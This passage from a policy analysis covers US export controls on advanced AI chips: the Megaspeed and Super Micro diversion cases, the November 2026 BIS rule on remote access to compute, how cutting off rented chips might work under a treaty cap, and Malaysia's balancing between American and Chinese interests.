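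How much the listing adds is disputed even for new chips. Chris McGuire, the former American official who had warned about purchases by Chinese subsidiaries, noticed that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so McGuire argued that the omission would leave Megaspeed's access to them essentially unchanged. BIS rejected that reading, and its spokesman told Gulf News (*Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*) that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

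BIS appears to have the better argument on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that another American rule already covers them worldwide, wherever they are made. The omission could still matter for weaker chips outside that rule. Since November 19, shipments of advanced chips to local companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand have needed a license, so the listing mainly adds a presumption that BIS will refuse one.

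### The Super Micro prosecution

American prosecutors have made more specific allegations in another case. In March 2026, they charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and others over an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls. According to the indictment, the defendants arranged the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian firm identified only as "Company-1", and brokers then sent most of them on to China.

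Epoch AI reports that the indictment expressly describes only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion total. It estimates that the total would correspond to roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had far too little capacity to store or use the servers it was ordering. An inspector could look for the same mismatch at other companies by comparing their orders with the space and electricity at their data centers.

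Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) said that Company-1 is OBON, a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort, and that Alibaba was one of several end customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Megaspeed and Company-1 appear to be separate firms with different suppliers.

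The indictment's allegations, including its figures, have not yet been proven at trial. In their November statement, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations, presumably including this one. Even so, the evidence that chips reached China looks stronger here than for Megaspeed, because prosecutors have alleged a specific quantity and period. Epoch AI makes a similar judgment, assuming that at least half of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China but setting its lower bound for Megaspeed at zero.

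### The delay before action

BIS inspected Megaspeed within months of its first large purchases, but did not list it until 26 months after finding the boxes in Johor. Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia hardware in the summer of 2024, around the time of the inspection, and roughly another $1 billion over the following nine months. Nvidia did not ship Blackwells in quantity until the end of 2024, so almost all of the more than 68,000 Blackwells in Bloomberg's count must have arrived after the inspection.

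In an October 2025 letter published by his office, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed. BIS then added no companies to the Entity List for 13 months, so much of the delay had little to do with detection. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) warns that such a pause weakens the list, because smuggling networks keep switching to new intermediaries.

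Commerce listed Megaspeed about two weeks after news reports on personal ties between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay and questioned whether Nvidia had checked its customer properly. Nvidia has since formed an export control committee, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

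In the Super Micro case, the charges came about ten months after the shipments of spring 2025. But BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, so public dates can make enforcement look slower than it was. Even so, a government that wanted to stop a forbidden training run would have to act within weeks, and neither case suggests that the present system can reliably do that.

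Large diversions are also hard to see in ordinary trade records. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and it considers its total almost certainly too low.

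Epoch AI has tried to estimate what such records miss. By its count, public allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with Super Micro and Megaspeed accounting for nearly 90%. It then discounts doubtful cases and allows for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted compute has come to light, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. Each detected chip therefore represents four diverted chips under the central assumption, but only 1.25 if the true share is 80%. Epoch AI chose these rates partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so they are educated guesses.

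As a check, it made a second estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and the amount each might sell. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined median is 660,000 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total compute. These figures cover only chips physically moved into China, so an inventory of offshore compute based on import records could count the same chips again in Malaysia or Thailand.

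## The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring a license to supply advanced AI chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. The rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50), is the closest thing so far to an actual cut-off of a rival's rented compute.

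BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while the agency takes comments until January 19, 2027. The announcement from BIS (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign that the departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

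### Why renting was not an export

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a cloud customer may receive none of these. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through a grid or cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The opinions predate the market for AI chips, but companies could still rely on them when Chinese developers began renting H100s.

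The Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips abroad, regardless of who rented them. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license worldwide for advanced chips and set caps for many countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries did not need a license, nor did anyone ordering no more than 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could get a single authorization to build around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains.

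In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its warning that month, the Commerce Department treated the training of Chinese models as a red flag for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting those uses risked being added to the Entity List. It was much less clear that the warning covered training an ordinary commercial model for ByteDance.

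The House of Representatives passed a bill to change the law itself, the Remote Access Security Act, on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republican and two Democratic sponsors for the Senate version, S. 3519. The bill had not become law by November 18, the day before the BIS rule took effect. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

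### What section 744.24 requires

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a supplier to get a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data center that gives companies from restricted places access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". This is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The restricted places are Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

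The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted customers can use, so a building with 50,000 chips stays below it if Chinese companies have access to only 700 H100s. The hypothetical Bangkok cluster of 10,000 H100s, all rented to one Chinese developer, has about 158 million TPP, or 13 times the threshold. The cluster that ByteDance planned with Aolani would have 108 times the threshold.

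BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among them. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system, and a digital link is enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the text leaves open whether an operator must combine the access it sells to separate Chinese customers. It is therefore unclear whether an operator needs a license if five unrelated Chinese firms each rent 200 H100s in one building.

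A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators, and each operator would have to count only its own share. Chips scattered like this are of little use for one large training run. If the developer connected them well enough to train together, they might become linked data centers, but the individual operators might not know.

Section 744.24 also covers a company outside China if its ultimate parent is in China. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, which is Nscale's customer in Norway, therefore counts as Chinese. Suppliers must find out whether the data center screens its customers for direct or indirect ownership or control from a restricted country. BIS included this check to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. It should expose customers like the Malaysian company through which Chinese engineers rented servers in 2025, if someone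 traces the owners of that company's offshore parent.

A supplier also needs a license if it knows that a non-Chinese customer is using the compute to train a model for a Chinese company, to take part in such training, or merely to provide models to such a company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this requires suppliers to do more checking. A supplier would have to ask what its customers' customers are doing, and its existing contracts may not give it the right to know.

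The most important provision for chips already abroad covers changes of use. Suppose a Malaysian operator lawfully imports servers for a Japanese bank, and a year later rents them to Alibaba. BIS treats the switch to a restricted use as a transfer within Malaysia, even though the servers have not moved or changed hands, and whoever possesses them needs a license for it. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them. Suppliers must warn recipients of this obligation when they deliver chips without a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

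A supplier cannot protect itself by remaining ignorant, because the export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that a restricted use will occur. If a data center will not or cannot provide enough information about how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A company that re-exports a foreign-built server for such a use also cannot argue that the server has too little American content to fall under the regulations.

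Compute used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system" needs no license if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content and may not generate anything new, which rules out chatbots. The system that picks the next video on TikTok could qualify.

This exception may be very large. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor with likely Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* identifies that company as probably ByteDance. Chips that rank videos can generally train language models too, so a developer preparing to break a cap could keep a stock of recommender chips that looks licensed and reassign them when needed. That would be an unlicensed change of use, but the developer could make the switch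 in software much faster than an inspector could discover it.

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they wish to continue. Filing an application by then is not enough. BIS does not define "significant volume", though WilmerHale suspects that it means the 12 million threshold. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". It is clearer from this wording that the operator could be denied new chips than that it must switch off the ones it has.

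The rule does not cover data centers in the United States because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company can still rent a cluster in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. The US government has far more direct power over a cluster on its own soil than over one abroad, so this gap is a smaller problem for a treaty than it looks.

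### Licenses for five more countries

A second provision applies to the chips themselves, whoever will use them. Since November 19, anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, has needed a license. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case and consider how well the destination enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials.

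Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license. Instead, their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports would be a useful start for an inventory under a compute cap, but they cover only deliveries to these recipients and do not show who later logs in.

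American ownership does not exempt an operator from section 744.24. Oracle can bring chips to its site on Batam, Indonesia, without a country license, but it still needs a license to provide Chinese customers with compute above the threshold there. The exclusion from the country license gives American cloud companies a clear advantage over local competitors in the five countries. It also means that operators Washington can regulate directly control more of the compute there.

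### How much training the threshold allows

According to the National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five racks of 72 B200s to exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer order each year without a license.

At 40% utilization, 758 H100s deliver about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Over 90 days they perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

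Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, one of the largest published estimates for any model. That is more than 200 times what the threshold cluster can do in 90 days, and the largest runs of 2026 may well be bigger. The same cluster would need the following times to finish other runs:

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest proposed ceiling for one run | 10^24 | 39 days |
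| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 116 days |
| A run at a looser ceiling | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a frontier training run on any single cluster that needs no license, but too high to enforce the strictest caps. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need a much lower reporting threshold for rented chips, because a cluster that needs no license could reach that cap in less than six weeks.

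ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented remotely supply about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. The share is higher for training because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk advises treating these numbers as illustrative, and its April estimate was much higher, at more than a third of all Chinese compute.

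Their model measures the rule's effect as a delay in when China's frontier compute reaches a given level. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title would thus correspond to stopping about half of the rented compute. The share stopped depends on how many licenses BIS grants, how broadly it interprets the recommender exception, and how much compute reaches Chinese firms through intermediaries.

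BIS has said little about its licensing policy. It expects about a hundred more applications a year and has listed no factors for judging those under section 744.24. One recent case suggests that it will not approve large Chinese requests. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented compute. The House of Representatives disclosed on November 19 that BIS had returned the applications without action.

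### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of items. It is unclear whether the Act also lets BIS control a computing service that a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale concludes that it is uncertain whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

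BIS's best answer to this objection is probably that the rule attaches the license to the chips and defines a new use of them as a transfer, so the agency can argue that it still regulates items. The argument is weaker for a service that began before the rule, because the use of the chips has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses are supposed to lift.

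Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS now maintains that this phrase always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company was their exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it had more than 50% of the data center's compute. On that reading, the B200s delivered to Osaka for Tencent's exclusive use may have needed a license in 2025. Nvidia's limit of 49% for Chinese customers is just below BIS's threshold.

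Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies to disclose violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and the National Law Review ridicules the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without companies being able to see it. The older opinions give companies a reasonable defense for past conduct, but they help much less with new deliveries, which section 744.24 explicitly addresses.

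Lawyers for the affected companies also object that the rule is hard to follow. An operator has to measure aggregate TPP across all its Chinese customers, decide which sites count as linked, and investigate its customers' customers, but the rule doesn't define "significant volume". Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comment period to challenge the threshold and the method of adding up access. Nvidia's earlier argument, that turning away Chinese cloud customers would give the business to foreign competitors, applies to the new rule too.

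### China's response

China's Commerce Ministry objected on November 17, two days before the rule took effect. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and claimed that the restrictions went against understandings between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The tariff truce between the countries is due to expire in January 2027, which gives Beijing an early chance to link the two disputes.

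Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the ministry also accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American law applied abroad. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* also cites unnamed Chinese experts who said such measures would not stop the country's steady progress in AI.

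Beijing's complaint about jurisdiction would also apply to a treaty. If the United States alone can decide when Chinese firms lose access to rented chips, China has a reason to demand that a cap not count those chips against China's allowance, or that Washington promise not to cut off access while China complies.

### Cutting off rented chips in a treaty crisis

Neither government has tried to stop a rival's training run during an arms-control dispute, so we can only infer how such an attempt would probably unfold. Suppose American officials conclude that a Chinese developer has begun a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in Malaysia, on a cluster the size of the one ByteDance planned with Aolani. The run would last about 36 days.

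Washington has to decide first. BIS could suspend a license, or use a provision in the new rule to tell individual companies by letter that they need one for specified items. It can send these letters as soon as officials agree, but reaching agreement may be the slowest step. Treasury and the National Security Council had to push the November rule through the Commerce Department, and BIS took 26 months to list Megaspeed. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule vigorously now that President Trump has pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier in November.

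The notice period matters even more than the paperwork. During a 90-day grace period like the one that ends in February, the Malaysian cluster could complete two runs of 10^26 FLOP with 18 days left over. A useful emergency order would have to take effect within days and require the operator to stop the run, because a threat to withhold future chips might come too late to affect it.

The operator can then close the customer's accounts within hours if it wants to. American companies are the most likely to obey quickly. In early November, before BIS had issued the rule, Oracle called off a deal that would reportedly have given Tencent 100,000 chips for five years, according to ChinaTalk. It did so after American officials expressed concern. Datasection in Japan would also have little reason to resist, because it can cancel Tencent's contract and expects to find another customer quickly.

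DayOne and Aolani would face a harder choice, because losing its largest customer could cost DayOne more than half its revenue, and Aolani may have borrowed against ByteDance's promise to rent. Both would still want new Nvidia chips and access to American banks after the crisis, so they would probably comply, though perhaps slowly and after asking their lawyers whether BIS had the authority.

A Chinese-owned operator could ignore Washington the longest. The Chinese government could order its parent company to keep the machines running, and the threat of future export restrictions has little force against a company already under them, such as Megaspeed, which has lost normal access to new American chips. Washington would then have to persuade the host state to cut the power or send in the police. The rule provides some leverage, because Commerce could respond to countries that tolerate evasion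 with measures including import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Both measures are slow compared with a 36-day run.

By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Malaysia could therefore shut down most of that tracked capacity. If it refused, American pressure on operators elsewhere would make little difference.

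A developer that had been sending checkpoints home would lose little work when the operator closed its account. A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is roughly 14 terabytes, assuming 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimizer state. Sending it would take about 31 hours at one gigabit per second, or three hours at ten.

If the cut-off came on day 20 of the 36-day run, completing the remaining 44% on the equivalent of 20,000 H100s in China would take another 64 days, while the full run on those chips would take 146. Moving to Huawei chips would add time for rewriting and testing the software. A cut-off in the first week would therefore delay the run much more than one in the fourth, and an operator could help by blocking large outgoing transfers before it closes the account.

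The threat of a cut-off should discourage an open breakout if Chinese planners believe the cut-off would come quickly, because they would then count only the chips at home and expect a breakout to take longer. But the threat works only while Chinese firms still have rented access to lose. Once the November rule has taken away their rented clusters, they have no such access left to protect by complying with a cap. Short, renewable licenses that lapsed if China violated the agreement would be a better deterrent than refusing every application, though they would also leave China more compute to misuse.

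A slow or widely advertised cut-off could hasten a breakout. A developer that expects to lose 36,000 chips in 90 days has good reason to start its largest run now, especially if the run can finish within the notice period. Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity before the rule took effect.

Beijing's natural response, over several years, is to put more chips on its own territory, where neither a foreign operator nor a host state can switch them off. The November rule is also meant to slow this by making it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced chips made abroad. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk.

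## Malaysia between American chips and Chinese customers

The Malaysian government could shut down most of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants, but it is less clear whether the government would. Malaysia needs American chips, wants Chinese customers, and would rather not choose between them. In March 2026, Deputy Trade Minister Sim Tze Tzin promoted Southeast Asia to investors as a "stable, neutral, peaceful region", according to CNA's *Malaysia says approved investments hit record high of US$108 billion in 2025* (2026).

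### What Malaysia has at stake

Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, but only 55 were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Together, the 117 could draw up to about 23.5 gigawatts, according to Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani, cited in Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* puts capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 6% of that maximum, and cites an industry estimate that half of it serves the Chinese market. Chinese firms do not necessarily use half of Malaysia's AI chips, because some of this capacity runs ordinary servers for social media and online shopping.

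The investment figures come from the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which counts projects it has approved. They belong to different totals:

| Approved, January–September 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| RM350.4 billion | All investment, domestic and foreign, in every sector |
| RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) | Data centers and cloud computing, 86 projects, 35.2% of the RM350.4 billion |
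| RM212.3 billion | Foreign investment in every sector |
| RM60.0 billion from the United States, RM38.6 billion from China, RM38.5 billion from Singapore | Parts of the RM212.3 billion |

The country figures in Tamil Murasu's *மலேசியாவின் 2026 முதலீடுகள்* (2026) cover all investment, including factories, so they do not show how much of the data center money is American or Chinese. Singapore's share may also include investment by subsidiaries of companies based elsewhere.

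The American lead is new. Malaysia approved only RM11.3 billion of American investment in the first nine months of 2025. For the full year, it approved RM15.1 billion from the United States and about RM58 billion each from Singapore and China (Tan 2026, *Johor leads as Malaysia’s approved investments hit record RM426.7 billion in 2025*). A few very large projects could reverse the order again.

Approvals also far exceed spending. Malaysia approved RM207.1 billion of foreign investment in 2025, while Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Statistics of Foreign Direct Investment (FDI) in Malaysia* (2026) records a net inflow of RM65.9 billion. Part of the gap arises because companies spend the approved money over several years and the net figure subtracts what investors withdraw.

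CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the American rule on remote access and chip licenses could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes six months of disruption to data center operations and the postponement of 25% of the capacity under construction. The reduction would be small for an economy that grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. One likely reason is that data centers spend heavily on imported servers, which add little to Malaysian output.

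Individual companies could lose far more. YTL Power runs data centers in Johor, and The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary operated Nvidia chips in one of them for Alibaba. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, RM5.5 billion, in the week the Megaspeed scandal broke. It called reports that its sites had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future data center capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the American rule. He said operators had reserved electricity early to lock in the price and had set aside half of it for Chinese clients.

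### From chip permits to disclosure duties

Malaysia first acted on July 14, 2025, when its trade ministry announced a permit requirement for moving high-performance American AI chips. President Trump had just threatened Malaysia with a 25% tariff in one of a series of letters that also warned about rerouted goods. Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, writes that the permits cover chips "entering or leaving" the country. Later accounts mention only exports, re-exports, transshipment and transit, and The Straits Times reports that importing AI chips requires no license. The narrower version fits better with the ministry's later admission that it did not know who the importers were.

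A permit requirement like this might catch a server being shipped from Johor to Shenzhen, but it doesn't stop a developer in Hangzhou from training a model on a server that stays in Johor.

The second step was a trade agreement that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and Trump signed in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025. In Article 5.2 of the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, published by Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), Malaysia agrees to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. It also agrees to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with firms on the Entity List. In return, the United States may take this cooperation into account when it administers its own export controls.

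Read literally, the clause would cover the November 2026 rule, at least if "in force" includes controls adopted after the signing. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes Article 5.2 more loosely, as a promise to cooperate, with any implementation subject to Malaysian law. Critics in Malaysia called the agreement an "act of surrender", but much of their anger was about Article 5.1, which concerns matching American import restrictions and has little to do with chips. The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* reports that Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, told lawmakers the deal reflected "the geopolitical reality we face as a freely trading nation".

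The agreement has never entered into force. It would do so 60 days after the two countries exchanged notices that they had completed their legal procedures. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the deal was meant to reduce, and in March Johari, who had succeeded Zafrul, declared the deal "null and void". But his government had received no formal notice from Washington, and within days The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) described the agreement's status as unclear. By July, Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In late November he was citing the agreement again to hold Washington to its promise of a 19% tariff. Malaysia therefore has no treaty obligation to follow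 American chip controls, but it can hardly claim the tariff ceiling while openly ignoring Article 5.2.

Malaysia's position on Megaspeed changed in November 2026. On November 10, Johari said that the authorities were not investigating Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix because they had no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later, he said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers. On November 13, the ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.

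Johari also announced at the November 12 event that data centers would have to disclose their operators, locations, electricity consumption and the number of GPUs (the type of chip used for AI) they import. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he was referring to companies planning new sites. Later reports describe a duty on data centers in general, which would be far more useful because the chips that Chinese firms already rent are in existing buildings. The government expects to introduce a data center bill in Parliament in 2027.

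Johari told The Star in a written reply that the duty would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). That coverage is enough to help Washington enforce its rule, but an inventory for a compute cap would also need to include Chinese-made chips.

On November 18, the day before the American rule took effect, Johari told Reuters that operators "should" comply with it. CNA's headline, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, changed this to "must". The government intended to inform all 117 projects once Washington had clarified the requirements. Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan was more definite a week later, when he said "We will comply" in an interview with Bloomberg TV.

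The blacklist notice of November 24 was also milder than it first sounded, because the investment authority would only be "advising" operators not to host, lease space to or serve Megaspeed and the six related firms, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The ministry threatened action only against parties that had broken a law. It also corrected the American list, which had placed three of the firms in Malaysia. Two were Malaysian and the third was Indonesian, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

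Malaysia still lacks the information to do much more. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on December 1, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of buyers. BIS should be able to compile one for new deliveries from the license applications and monthly reports it now receives. Chips already in the country are a bigger problem because colocation operators may not know who uses their tenants' machines, and confidentiality agreements bind most operators who do know.

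### American and Chinese leverage

Washington's most direct leverage is the supply of chips. The new license requirement lets BIS reward or punish Malaysian-owned operators one shipment at a time. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift toward American customers and operators without links to China. A fall in Chinese demand would do limited harm to the construction companies they follow, which work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

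Tariffs may matter even more. On November 25, the US Trade Representative proposed an additional 18% tariff on Malaysian goods. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports that it could rise to 25% if Washington is not satisfied with the outcome of consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the 2025 agreement. For now, Malaysia faces only a 10% tariff related to forced labor. Washington will set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027, the same quarter as the February deadline for data centers to get licenses for their Chinese customers.

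Malaysia exported RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, including RM56.2 billion of semiconductors, which the investigation has so far left out. Duties on the rest would be about RM10 billion a year higher at 25% than at 18%. CIMB's worst case is equivalent to about RM4 billion of output in an economy of roughly RM2 trillion. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since American importers pay the duties and only part of the cost falls on Malaysian exporters. Even so, a Malaysian minister appears to have at least as much reason to worry about tariffs as about chips.

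China offers Malaysia customers, investment and trade, and has been its largest trading partner since 2009. The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027* notes that Johari took reporters' questions about American tariffs at an event for a Malaysian assembly plant of the Chinese carmaker BYD. Beijing could press Malaysia by delaying approvals, steering tourists elsewhere or encouraging companies to build their next factory in another country. So far, it has directed its threat of countermeasures over the November rule at Washington.

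Chinese tenants have less leverage than their share of demand suggests. A tenant that leaves Johor in protest will face the same American rule on remote access in Jakarta, Manila or Osaka, and a shortage of good chips in China.

### How far a host can hedge

Some analysts doubt that host countries will simply follow the country that supplies the chips. Lee's *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia* argues that most governments in the region consider firm alignment with either power too risky because it would be hard to undo, so they try to get what they can from both. Chinese companies offer quick, affordable benefits, which a developing country may find hard to resist even when the American technology is better. Lee wrote the paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, with sponsorship from Google, which competes with those Chinese companies.

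His argument is persuasive for AI services, telecoms networks and technical standards, but less so for the chips in a large training cluster, because China is short of those itself. ByteDance and Alibaba probably would not have applied for 1.12 million American H200s for Southeast Asia if Chinese chips could do the same work in the same quantity. Chinese investors can pay for a building in Johor and its power lines, but they cannot buy a license for the Nvidia servers meant to go inside. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects without a clear way to comply with the American rules might struggle to get funding.

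Malaysia can still hedge in how it enforces the rules. It can promise to comply while issuing advice instead of orders, waiting for clarification from Washington and leaving the disclosure law until 2027. Each delay has an innocent explanation, and lack of information is a real obstacle, but the delays still give Chinese customers more time without Malaysia having to defy the United States.

American influence also depends on Washington continuing to approve chip exports. If BIS refused nearly every license for Malaysian-owned operators, those operators would have little to lose by serving Chinese customers on the machines they already have, and Chinese hardware would become more attractive to them even if it were slower. American influence could also weaken over several years if Chinese manufacturers produce enough training chips to export.

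Singapore has less reason to hedge on chips. Lee describes it as rich enough to choose its partners, and says it works mainly with Western companies on AI while limiting its reliance on China. It matters more as a base for companies than as a location for servers, since Megaspeed, Aolani and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex all have their headquarters or registration there. Singapore can therefore question owners and directors even when the servers are in Johor. Its investigators also complained in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

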